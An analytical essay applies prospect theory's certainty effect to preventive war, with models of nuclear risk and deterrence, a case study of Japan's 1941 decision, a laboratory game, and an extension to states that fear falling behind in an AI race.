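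The strength of the weighting has little effect on the break-even nuclear risk. When δ varies from 0.55 to 0.83 and the exponent stays at 0.88, the break-even risk stays between about 0.13 and 0.18 percent. Stronger weighting makes an ordinary war look better but a small nuclear risk look worse, and the two effects nearly cancel out. With all the averages from Imai and colleagues, who use a slightly different weighting formula, the break-even risk is 0.34 percent.

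The result can also be stated as the lowest chance of success at which the leader will fight. In *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026) build a general measure of attitudes to risk from such thresholds. Without nuclear risk, a leader who goes by average losses needs a 28.6 percent chance of success. The value function lowers this to 25.6 percent, and the decision weights lower it to 12.6 percent. The assumed 25 percent chance is just below the second threshold and far above the third.

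In the earlier case where half of all victories only delay the decline, war scores 57.6 and decline scores 57.5, which puts the case almost exactly on the third threshold. An analyst who overlooked the rival's ability to rebuild would predict war with some confidence, when the leader would be nearly indifferent between the two options.

### Deterrence models with a declining status quo

The political scientist Lisa Carlson and the economist Raymond Dacey studied similar choices in models that include an opponent. They used the traditional deterrence game, which they describe in *The assassin and the donor as third players* (2009). In this game, a Challenger either leaves the status quo alone or threatens a Defender. If threatened, the Defender either gives in or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger either escalates to war or backs down.

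A Challenger who would escalate should make the threat only if the chance of resistance is low enough. Under expected utility, the limit is the gap in value between the Defender giving in and the status quo, divided by the gap between the Defender giving in and war. In the example, the Challenger loses nothing if the Defender gives in, 100 if it accepts the status quo of decline, and 140 if it has to fight, so the limit is 100 ÷ 140, or 71 percent. The chance of resistance is 75 percent, so this Challenger makes no threat, which agrees with the comparison of average losses.

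*Sequential Decision Analysis of the Traditional Deterrence Game* (Carlson and Dacey, 2004) begins with a simple version of the game in which the status quo has a value of zero. It shows that, for some combinations of values, probabilities and weights, a Challenger who follows prospect theory makes the opposite choice from one who follows expected utility. An observer who assumed expected utility might then think that the Challenger who followed prospect theory had misread the situation.

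The version closest to the problem of decline is in Carlson and Dacey (2006), *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*. It tests two common claims in international relations, one about Challengers who value the status quo positively and one about Challengers who value it negatively. These claims rest on the simplified view that leaders avoid risks when they are ahead and take them when they are behind. Carlson and Dacey found that the claims hold only under certain conditions. The analyst has to compare the value of the status quo with the other payoffs, as well as know whether the status quo is good or bad and how likely a loss is. In the worked example, the leader faces an unacceptable sure loss throughout, yet accepts it if a failed war would bring a loss greater than 170.

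Carlson and Dacey (2008) report in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* that a very small change in the value of the status quo can decide whether the Challenger makes a threat. In the second step of the worked example, which uses the value function and true probabilities, raising the loss from decline from 100 to 101 likewise changes the choice from decline to war. The third step is more robust, because the leader would prefer decline only if the loss from it fell below 82. Any model with a threshold gives unstable answers near it, so the result does not mean that every real decision is so finely balanced, but an analyst should report how far the estimates are from the threshold.

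Butler (2007), in *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, noted that formal models of this kind are rare and added one in which states bargain. Bargaining matters because a rival can offer better terms than the fixed decline assumed in the worked example. In the standard bargaining model, war damages both sides, so there is always some division of the disputed good that both prefer to fighting. Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, put the 1992 formulas into this model and assumed that each side regarded anything short of its ideal outcome as a loss. Either diminishing sensitivity or probability weighting could then eliminate every acceptable settlement, but loss aversion alone could not. In one version with fairly mild distortions, no settlement was possible if each side had between roughly a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning. The result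 depends heavily on the reference points, so it fits a dispute in which both states feel entitled to the whole good better than one in which the rising state would see any concession as a gain.

### How far to trust the calculation

The scale used to measure losses is the least secure part of the calculation. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, argues that diminishing sensitivity has no meaning unless equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of something. Dollars meet this condition, but most foreign policy decisions involve a mixture of aims that nobody can measure in common units. In O'Neill's example, the same investor making the same investment counts as risk-seeking if the outcomes are measured as interest rates and as risk-averse if they are measured as the sums of money those rates produce.

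The losses of 100, 140 and 2,000 have no such units, so it is unclear what an exponent of 0.88 does to them. If the analyst chose the numbers to reflect how bad the leader finds each outcome, they already include diminishing sensitivity, and the exponent counts it twice. The analyst can avoid this by setting the exponent to 1. Without nuclear risk, war then has a weighted loss of 87.7, compared with 100 for decline, so the leader still fights. The break-even nuclear risk falls from 0.18 percent to about 0.07 percent, because the exponent no longer shrinks the largest loss relative to the smaller ones. The analyst still needs evidence for the numbers, such as what the leader has been willing to sacrifice to avoid each outcome.

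Researchers also disagree about the theory itself. Tversky and Kahneman called their own cumulative formula "unlikely to be accurate in detail". Harrison and Swarthout (2023), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that a rival model, rank-dependent utility, described choices in their experiments better overall. That model keeps probability weighting but has no reference point. If this model is right, an analyst can still study the effect of certainty but should put less effort into establishing whether a leader sees decline as a loss.

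For these reasons, the scores are a poor basis for predicting what a particular leader will do, and a difference of one or two points means nothing. They are more useful for deciding what to investigate. In the example, changing the exponent from 0.71 to 0.975 does not alter the choice under the 1992 weights, but whether the leader ignores a 2 percent nuclear risk matters a great deal. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for records of what the leader said and did about escalation, and for evidence of doubt about whether decline is certain, since such doubt can also change the choice.

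If decline scores better than war in the calculation under all reasonable parameter values, the certainty effect probably did not cause the war.

Prospect theory only describes how people choose, so war can score better than decline without being the wiser choice. An adviser who used the weighted scores to argue for war would build the leader's distortion of the odds into the advice.

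## Checking the method against Japan's decision of 1941 and laboratory games

Japan's decision to attack the United States in December 1941 is a good case for testing the method because Japan's leaders left detailed records and often described their position as a choice between decline and a dangerous war. The case can show how leaders treat a sure loss, but not a small chance of nuclear escalation, because no country had nuclear weapons at the time.

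### The embargo and the American terms

By July 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years. When its troops moved into southern French Indochina that month, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands supported him. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, Jeffrey Record (2009) estimates that the resulting embargo deprived Japan of 80 percent of the oil it needed.

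According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of a US Army history, Teiichi Suzuki, the president of Japan's Planning Board, expected the blockade to make the country collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval general staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. At that point he advised abandoning the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the United States.

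American shipbuilding added to the pressure. Japan's navy had about 70 percent of the US Navy's tonnage in late 1941. Record reports that the Japanese expected the figure to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

The United States would not restore trade until Japan withdrew from Indochina and China. On 12 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, proposed a formal withdrawal from China that would leave some troops there in practice. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused any concession. Konoe resigned a few days later, and Tojo replaced him. On 5 November the government agreed to make two last proposals to Washington and to go to war if they failed. On 26 November the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied with a note that again required withdrawal, and on 1 December Japan decided to fight.

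### The patient and the operation

On 5 September the Emperor questioned his military chiefs about their plans. Konoe, who was present, described the meeting in his memoirs, which the US Congress later printed in the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*. He wrote that Nagano compared Japan to a seriously ill patient who was in danger of gradual decline without an operation. The operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope of saving his life. Nagano was willing to see diplomacy through to the end, but if it failed he wanted to operate.

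The comparison closely resembles the choice between certain decline and risky war. But as Konoe recalled it, Nagano spoke of a *danger* of decline rather than a sure loss. The exact wording is weak evidence, since it comes from a translation of one listener's memoirs.

The text of Nagano's statement to the conference of 6 September, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, is better evidence. Nagano warned that stocks of oil and other war materials were shrinking daily and that by the second half of 1942 Japan would find it difficult to oppose the United States. He also admitted that Japan had no way to conquer the United States or break its will to fight. But he added that his views assumed war could not be avoided. Like Moltke in 1912, he treated a future war as certain, so he was comparing war now with war later on worse terms.

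Record quotes a bleaker remark, which he dates to an imperial conference in the same month. In it, Nagano says that Japan faces ruin whether it fights or submits, and must therefore fight. The remark is not in the text of Nagano's 6 September statement, so an analyst should use it cautiously. If Nagano believed it, the certainty effect cannot explain his preference, because he would have seen both options as certain disasters and chosen war as the more honourable one.

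### The options as the leaders described them

Japan's leaders had at least three options: going to war, waiting under the embargo, or accepting the American terms. Waiting would have kept Japan's position in China for a time but used up the oil. Accepting the terms would have restored trade but cost Japan its gains in China. The table lists the main outcomes with the words officials used to describe them.

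| Option | Outcome | How likely the leaders thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait under the embargo | Exhaustion of oil and other stocks | Suzuki expected collapse within two years |
| Accept the American terms | Loss of Japan's gains in China | Army leaders treated it as sure |
| War | Success in the first operations | The high command was "extremely confident" |
| War | A long war | Nagano saw "a strong possibility" |
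| War | American surrender | "Well-nigh impossible", in a paper for the 6 September conference |
| War | A settlement after American opinion turned against the war | Something the same paper could not exclude |

None of these statements includes a percentage for the most important outcome, a settlement that left Japan better off than not fighting. The army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told the Emperor that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. The Emperor recalled that Sugiyama had promised to finish the war in China in one month. On 29 November former prime ministers asked Tojo about the risks of a long war. In his later *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo recalled that the government had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate but had no definite plan for ending the war.

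Two admirals at the same meeting, Mitsumasa Yonai and Keisuke Okada, thought that Japan did not have to choose between fighting and giving in. They favoured staying out of war even if the talks failed, and preparing for new talks. They feared that war would itself cause a sudden fall in supplies. The others at the meeting did not support them.

The method can show how hopeful Japan's leaders had to be about war, or how bad they had to think decline was, to choose to fight. Suppose war would either save Japan from the whole loss from decline or end in defeat. The table shows how large the loss from defeat could be, as a multiple of the loss from decline, before a leader would stop preferring war.

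| Chance that war prevents the loss | Limit for a leader who goes by average losses | Limit with the 1992 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.45 |

If the leaders gave war a one-in-ten chance and thought defeat would be twice as bad as decline, the 1992 formulas predict that they would have kept the peace. Prospect theory can therefore explain the war only if the leaders either rated their chances fairly highly or thought decline was nearly as bad as defeat. There is some evidence that they thought decline was that bad. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Privy Council, argued late in 1941 that yielding would give up Japan's gains from its wars with China and Russia, as well as those in Manchuria. But this is evidence about the size of the loss, not about how much weight the leaders gave to its certainty.

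### Explanations from prospect theory

Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, tested the theory on transcripts of the leaders' deliberations. Using content analysis, which classifies statements by fixed rules, they found that the reference point in a statement was systematically associated with the riskiness of the policy the speaker recommended. The group's reference point made the decision a choice between losses, and Levi and Whyte concluded that the leaders went to war to avoid losses they saw as certain.

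The transcripts covered meetings from 2 July to 1 December. Levi and Whyte identified the leaders' reference point as the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, the Japanese-led bloc that the government hoped to build. Measured from that goal, even a compromise that kept the peace was a loss. An analyst who had assumed the usual reference point, the status quo, would therefore have underestimated how much the leaders thought they were losing.

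The study is evidence that leaders who see themselves as losing recommend riskier policies. It is weaker evidence for the certainty effect, because diminishing sensitivity predicts the same association. A test of the certainty effect would also have to classify how sure each speaker was of the loss and check whether speakers who called it inevitable recommended more risk than those who were less sure but expected an equally large loss on average. The causation could also be reversed, because someone who already wanted war had good reason to describe peace as a loss.

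An earlier study, *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* (Levi and Tetlock, 1980), tested whether the stress of the crisis had made the leaders' thinking simpler and found only weak evidence that it had. The study therefore gives little support to panic as an alternative explanation.

The economic historian Kuniaki Makino starts from what Japan's leaders knew. His 2018 book, whose Japanese title means "The Economists and the Outbreak of War between Japan and the United States", is about the Akimaru Unit, a group of economists working for the army. Makino writes in a conference paper on the unit's conclusions that the army founded it after losing to Soviet forces at Nomonhan in 1939. It was to find the weakest points of likely enemies and work out how long Japan's own economy could last. One of its leading members was Hiromi Arisawa, an economist on leave from Tokyo Imperial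 University after his arrest in 1938. In a later paper on the unit's reports, Makino writes that the first volume of its study of the British and American economies was found among Arisawa's papers.

Japan's leaders knew about the gap in economic strength that the economists described, so they did not go to war believing the two countries were equals. According to *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's (2014) review of the historian Eri Hotta's book on 1941, the Japanese government itself estimated American industrial output at 74 times Japan's. Record puts the American advantage at about ten to one, presumably on a different measure, but the gap is large on either figure.

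Makino uses prospect theory to explain why Japan's leaders chose war even though they knew about the gap. Under the embargo, decline looked certain. War would very probably end in disaster, but there was a small chance that Germany would defeat Britain and the United States would lose interest in fighting. On this account, the leaders gave that small chance too much weight. If war is treated as having only two possible outcomes, this means they underweighted the very likely defeat while giving the certain decline its full weight.

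Makino's explanation comes closest to the certainty effect, because it depends on a loss being sure and not just large. But Makino applies an experimental finding to the case without testing whether it holds there. Makino also considers how Japan's divided leadership affected the choice. Tsuneki (2019), introducing a symposium on the book, notes that it examines the link between a split chain of command and the attraction of high-risk options, and that it departs from the view that war was inevitable.

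Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, disagrees on that last point and calls the decision inevitable. He criticises Levi and Whyte for treating the conference participants as one decision-maker, although they represented rival institutions. He also objects that transcripts from the last five months are not enough to distinguish loss aversion from groupthink, the pressure for agreement in a close-knit group under stress. His own study treats the army as the decision-maker and follows its aims in China from the years after the Russo-Japanese War.

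Kobayashi reduces the army's choice to full withdrawal from China or war with the United States. He argues that a rational army would never have chosen war, because defeat was very likely and would force it out of China anyway, with enormous additional losses. It chose war because withdrawal had come to mean giving up everything it had worked for. Manchuria had supplied fewer resources than the army hoped, so it pushed further into China, and each failure strengthened its commitment. On 5 November Tojo cited the million men sent to China, the dead and wounded, four years of hardship and the tens of billions of yen spent as reasons the army could not leave. Kobayashi also cites resentment of American immigration laws and of a world order that, in the army's view, denied Japan its proper rank.

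Kobayashi explains in detail why withdrawal seemed so bad to the army, but he does not show the certainty effect. He describes probability weighting at the start of the article but bases his conclusion on loss aversion, which cannot by itself explain a choice between two options that both contain losses. He assigns no odds to the outcomes of war. Tojo's appeal to past sacrifices is also an example of the sunk-cost error, which could make withdrawal unacceptable even to someone who weighted every probability correctly.

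The word "inevitable" is too strong for a theory that describes tendencies. Kobayashi himself says prospect theory offers a perspective for analysis and is not a general law. His article also reports that in 1938 the army general staff planned to reduce its forces in China step by step if the war there had not ended by 1940. The staff gave way when field commanders objected, but senior officers had evidently been able to imagine a partial withdrawal, which counts against inevitability.

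### The commitment problem

A declining state may also fight for reasons other than distorted probabilities. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) summarises the argument, which the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell developed. Both states would do better with some peaceful division of benefits than with a costly war, but the declining state distrusts the rising state's promise to keep to that division because the rising state could gain by demanding more once it is stronger. If the shift in power is so large that nothing the rising state can hand over today makes up for it, the declining state does better by fighting while it is still strong.

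The argument is somewhat persuasive for Japan. *The Pacific War*, a chapter of a Waseda University thesis, tests a power-shift theory of preventive war on the case. It emphasises the growth of the US Navy and the oil embargo, which convinced Japanese leaders that their decline was decisive and that only war could stop it. Record argues that Japan would have remained dependent even if the United States had resumed oil sales, because it could have stopped them again whenever it wanted something else. He also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who regards the decision as rational because the leaders debated two repugnant alternatives at length.

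But the commitment argument holds only if war now is better than peace, and much of the Japanese reasoning shows only that war now was better than war later. Falling naval ratios give a country that is bound to fight a good reason to do so early, but they don't justify war if a tolerable peace is available. Many Japanese leaders had come to think war was unavoidable, yet Record notes that they did not consider how hard it might have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch colonies.

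The United States and Japan also distrusted each other. According to Kingston, Japan moved into southern Indochina while still discussing the neutrality of the whole colony with the United States. Distrust can therefore help explain why the talks collapsed, but this does not show that Japan mainly feared a broken American promise.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

If certainty mattered, Japan's leaders would have become less willing to fight on learning that decline was less certain but would be worse if it came, with the average loss unchanged. Under the commitment argument, this news would have no special importance. That argument predicts that they would have accepted peace if the United States had guaranteed the terms in a way it could not withdraw, but not if it had only promised them.

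The leaders' own estimates of the odds would also help, because a leader influenced by the certainty effect may fight even when war has a slightly lower expected utility than peace.

The embargo was nearly a natural experiment on the effect of certainty, but it also made the decline faster and larger. In a passage Record quotes, the historian Akira Iriye writes that it replaced the leaders' uncertainty with "a sense of clear-cut alternatives". If leaders became readier to fight at that moment, certainty might be the reason, but either of the other changes would have made war more attractive without any certainty effect. Moreover, Nagano's first reaction to the oil shortage was to recommend an agreement.

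Japan's last offers are more informative. In the second of the November proposals, Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once if the United States would supply oil, restore trade and stay out of Japan's negotiations with China. Morton reports that even after the final order to attack, Japan would have suspended its operations if the talks had succeeded. The terms he lists include no limit on American shipbuilding. Leaders whose main fear was that a stronger United States would break its promises should have been reluctant to accept terms that let it grow stronger. The offer suggests that the immediate loss of oil mattered more to Japan's leaders than this fear did, although they may have made the offer expecting a refusal.

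Konoe's memoirs describe a growing belief in Tokyo that the United States was dragging out the talks because delay helped it. That belief fits an explanation based on shifting power. But in Konoe's account of the decisive meeting on 12 October, the ministers argued about troops in China and whether the talks could succeed, and none of them asked whether the United States would keep its side of a bargain.

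Neither set of evidence isolates the effect of certainty. An oil agreement would have removed a loss that looked certain, but the loss was also large, and its size is enough to explain why a rational leader would accept the agreement. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need two things that the conference statements don't contain: a leader's estimate of the chance of a favourable settlement, and a change in how certain decline seemed that left its average size the same.

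### Japan's decision of 1904

Japan had also gone to war against a larger power, Russia, in 1904. *Domestic Politics and Prospect Theory in International Conflict* (Rothman 2011) uses that decision to examine the limits of psychological explanation. It compares military leaders with business people. Arguments about security are taken as a sign that a group saw itself as facing losses, and arguments about the economy as a sign that it saw possible gains. The two groups' attitudes to risk matched what prospect theory predicts.

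The decision depended on both the groups' attitudes toward risk and their connections to the people who made it. Two governments with the same mixture of cautious and risk-seeking groups could choose differently if different groups had access to ministers. Rothman therefore recommends using prospect theory carefully and alongside other factors.

His indicators have a weakness, because officers talk about security as part of their profession and may also favour war for professional reasons. A link between security arguments and risk-taking therefore need not come from how they framed the choice. Like Levi and Whyte's study, the comparison concerns gains and losses. It does not separate a sure loss from a probable one, so it does not test the certainty effect.

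### A laboratory game of preventive war

Researchers can change one condition of a decision and run it again in a laboratory, which they cannot do with a historical case. Abbink and colleagues turned the commitment problem into a game for two players. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight ends the game and costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner receives 20. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second.

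The prediction follows from working backwards.

1. In the second stage, fighting is worth 20 × 0.30 − 5 = 1 token on average to the declining player. Someone who has already accepted a first offer of more than 1 token would lose by fighting, so the rising player can offer nothing more.
2. The declining player can therefore expect at most 10 tokens from peace, and only if the rising player gives up the whole of the first stage.
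3. Fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.80 − 5 = 11 tokens. This is more than 10, so the declining player should always fight.

In a second version, the chance of winning in the first stage was 70 percent, so fighting was worth only 9 tokens, and the rising player could prevent a fight by offering that much. In a third version, the chance was 80 percent again, but the computer enforced the rising player's promises for the second stage, so the rising player could offer 11 tokens across the two stages.

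The researchers ran these versions with 230 students at Nanjing Audit University. The students played 20 rounds in groups of ten, with changing partners and roles.

| Version | Prediction | Share of declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning, promises not binding | War | 56.6% |
| 70% chance of winning, promises not binding | Peace | 41.0% |
| 80% chance of winning, promises binding | Peace | 44.3% |

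Both changes reduced the number of wars by a statistically significant amount, as the commitment argument predicts. Promises that the rising player was free to break made no detectable difference to the declining player's decision. When promises were binding, declining players fought in 31.8 percent of cases if the total offer was at least 11 tokens and in 59.8 percent if it was lower. Rising players offered less than 11 tokens in 42.2 percent of cases, so some of the wars in the third version came from their unwillingness to offer more.

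The players behaved far less uniformly than the theory implies, with war every time in the first version and never in the other two. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first version, only 46.8 percent of declining players fought. Abbink and colleagues suggest that some of the others preferred a safe 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, or thought the offer was fair. Fairness probably also explains some of the fighting. Declining players who reached the second stage of the first version fought in 11 percent of cases, almost always after total offers below 10 tokens, although fighting lost them tokens on average.

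Raising the cost of fighting from 5 to 9 tokens almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage. Abbink and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign for states with nuclear weapons. But the players knew that fighting would cost them 9 tokens, whereas leaders who fight face a small chance of nuclear war, which they may overweight or ignore.

The game cannot test the certainty effect in the choice between decline and war, because its declining player never faces a sure loss. A player who accepts 10 tokens has a sure gain, while one who fights has an 80 percent chance of a net gain of 15 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5, so certainty favours peace. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas for gains and losses, the sure 10 tokens score 7.6 and fighting scores 4.2. The formulas therefore predict that players will accept, but nearly half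 of them fought.

A suitable game would give the declining player tokens at the start and present peace as a loss of some of them. In one group, peace would bring a sure loss of 10 tokens. In another, it would bring an 80 percent chance of losing 12.5, which is the same average loss. If the first group fought more often, certainty would be a likely cause, although researchers would have to measure diminishing sensitivity separately.

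### From laboratory subjects to states

Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, asked whether the experimental findings were valid and whether they applied to high-stakes decisions that groups make when facing an opponent. In most experiments on prospect theory, unlike in war, one person chooses alone, for a modest or imaginary sum, and no opponent reacts.

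The replication in 19 countries partly addresses doubts about the validity of the findings, since it found the same direction of effect for losses almost 25 years after Levy wrote. It used hypothetical money, so it does not answer the question about high stakes. McDermott replies that leaders keep ordinary habits of mind in office, which is reasonable but does not establish how strong those habits are when a country's survival is at stake.

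The objection about groups is harder to answer, as Japan's decision shows. Before the meeting of 12 October, a senior naval official privately told the cabinet secretary that the navy wanted to avoid war but could not say so openly. At the meeting, the navy minister left the decision to Konoe. Kingston, following Hotta, attributes such silence to personal pride, institutional interests and fear of assassination by younger officers. A government can thus choose war even though some of its most important members would prefer peace, and no set of decision weights for "Japan" can represent that.

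Levi and Whyte reply by studying the group itself and arguing that group discussion strengthens the willingness to take risks. This may be right, but it adds a second cause of the choice for war, so the decision is even weaker evidence for prospect theory. Kobayashi replies by treating the army, whose members thought alike, as the decision-maker. This makes the theory easier to apply but leaves out the navy's doubts and Konoe's attempts to compromise.

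Experiments like the one in Nanjing, where each player had to anticipate the other, better address Levy's point about opponents. Abbink and colleagues cite an earlier game by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, in which preventive wars were more common when the future counted for more. These experiments show that people respond to a rival's future power roughly as the commitment argument predicts, but they have not yet combined an opponent with a sure loss.

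An analyst can answer part of the objection by calculating the choice separately for each institution and then asking which could block the others. In Tokyo the army could block a settlement. Konoe could not continue negotiating without Tojo's support, and when Tojo withheld it the government fell.

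## Applying the method to a state that is behind in AI

The five steps still apply when leaders think a rival is ahead in artificial intelligence, but more of the work is finding out what those leaders believe. Japan's leaders in 1941 could count barrels of oil and compare the tonnage of two navies. Leaders today have much less to measure, and no state has yet suffered the decline they fear from falling behind in AI.

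A *lagging state* is one that believes a rival is ahead of it in advanced AI. Its leaders may fear that the rival will be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people. Most writers put the United States ahead and China behind, but the reasoning is the same if the roles are reversed. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

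Leaders see falling behind in AI as a loss only if they expected to be level or ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more often sceptical that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. A government that never set out to be first may not count second place as a loss, so a gap in AI does not by itself show that its leaders see themselves in decline.

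### Whether the decline is certain

Those who argue that second place would be a disaster expect AI systems to become capable of doing most AI research. Each generation would then help to build the next, and a small lead might grow quickly. The leading state could then interfere with its rivals' projects and build up an economic, industrial and finally military superiority that no rival could resist. Writers on AI call this superiority a decisive strategic advantage.

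Reaching superintelligence first would not be enough to make a state supreme, because the size of the lead matters more. Delaney points out that the United States would not automatically become supreme if it got there a week before China. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

The size of a lead in AI is hard to measure. States cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Public comparisons also leave out models that a laboratory has built but not released. The gap probably differs between tasks and changes as each side releases new models, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that treats a lead as permanent.

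A lead that stays the same in months can also grow in capability. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year. A three-month lead is then an advantage of about 19 percent. If AI research speeds up until the measure doubles every month, the same lead is an eightfold advantage. Someone who believes this acceleration is coming can think the present gap is small and still expect to lose badly. By contrast, Delaney argues that in a slow race, China would be in little danger of losing its place as a great power if its systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones.

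The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a large lead in AI might change little between nuclear powers. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together beforehand, and the rival could add decoys, hide its weapons or find new ways to deliver them. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI might lose marginal territory or influence but would be unlikely to lose its independence.

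Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They cite a comparison between people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair objection to ruling the danger out, but it applies equally to treating defeat as certain, because if nobody can foresee what superintelligence could do, nobody can be sure it would overcome nuclear weapons.

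### How a sudden jump could make defeat seem certain

The lagging state loses its independence only if several events happen. The table gives invented probabilities for each event, before and after the rival announces a dramatic advance. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

| Step | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| The rival reaches AGI first | 60% | 100% |
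| Its lead survives copying and theft | 50% | 80% |
| It turns the lead into great military superiority | 50% | 50% |
| That superiority overcomes nuclear deterrence | 20% | 20% |
| It uses its position to subjugate the lagging state | 50% | 50% |
| **All five** | **1.5%** | **4%** |

The jump makes the worst outcome more than twice as likely, but that outcome is still improbable. A leader could easily react as if it were certain, because the jump settles the question that intelligence agencies have been watching most closely, and the remaining questions are harder to picture. If the leader's advisers have always discussed what would happen "if they get there first", the later steps may already feel settled, which would be a case of pseudocertainty.

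The jump has to be visible to have this effect. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves very rapidly. Delaney expects such a process to take months or years, which would give China time to notice and respond. If the rival instead adds computing power and capability in small steps, there may be no single day when decline goes from looking probable to looking certain.

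In another chapter of the volume that contains Fearon's argument, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far each side has progressed. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable because states would share an understanding of the risks. The certainty effect is a reason to doubt this if one side is far ahead, because transparency would remove the lagging state's hope that it had misjudged the gap. If the two sides are close, transparency should help by showing the lagging state that its decline is not certain.

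### The lagging state's options

A state that is behind in AI has more options than certain decline or risky war. The table lists six, along with the point at which each could lead to nuclear escalation.

| Option | What leaders might hope for | Where nuclear escalation enters |
|---|---|---|
| Accept second place | Safety behind a nuclear deterrent | A later crisis in which the weaker side fears a disarming strike |
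| Race faster, with less safety work | Catching up or overtaking | Rushed military uses of AI, or an attack by the rival to stop the race |
| Steal the rival's technology | A smaller gap at low cost | Mainly through the rival's reaction if it discovers the theft |
| Sabotage the rival's projects | Delay | Retaliation, or damage that looks like preparation for war |
| Strike data centres | A longer delay | Retaliation for an attack on a nuclear power's territory |
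| Fight a wider war | Lasting prevention | Throughout the war, especially when one side is losing |

Accepting decline still carries some nuclear danger. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he thinks two states in an intense crisis might each fear that the other is about to strike. Acceptance therefore lacks the special appeal of an option that removes a risk completely.

Racing reduces the risk of defeat but adds a risk that people lose control of AI. It may also bring on the conflict it is meant to avoid. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also imply a greater risk of war between great powers. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. A lagging state that speeds up gives its rival the same motive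 to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear decisions.

War could seem unnecessary to a state that can steal its rival's best models late into the race, because it may never fall far enough behind to be at the rival's mercy. However, Delaney notes that a state with less computing power might be unable to compete even with the same models.

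Sabotage ranges from cyberattacks, which states already carry out on one another, to armed attacks on civilian AI projects, which would be far outside normal practice. Karl Mueller, an analyst of deterrence, points out in the same volume that covert attacks are hard to attribute, which weakens the threat of punishment. A lagging state may therefore see sabotage as a gamble with a small downside. But AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

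A strike on data centres would be hard to deny, and would probably delay the rival's programme rather than end it. A wider war might also begin elsewhere and spread to AI infrastructure. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more dangerous. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

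The certainty effect makes any gamble that might avoid a sure loss more attractive. A leader who cannot bear the prospect of decline would therefore be drawn to racing, theft and sabotage as well as to war, and these would usually look less damaging than war. If certainty strongly influences lagging states, the first sign should be more reckless competition.

### Conditions for a preventive attack

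In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when AGI might tempt a state to start a war. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive action would work, what the state would lose by taking it, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable.

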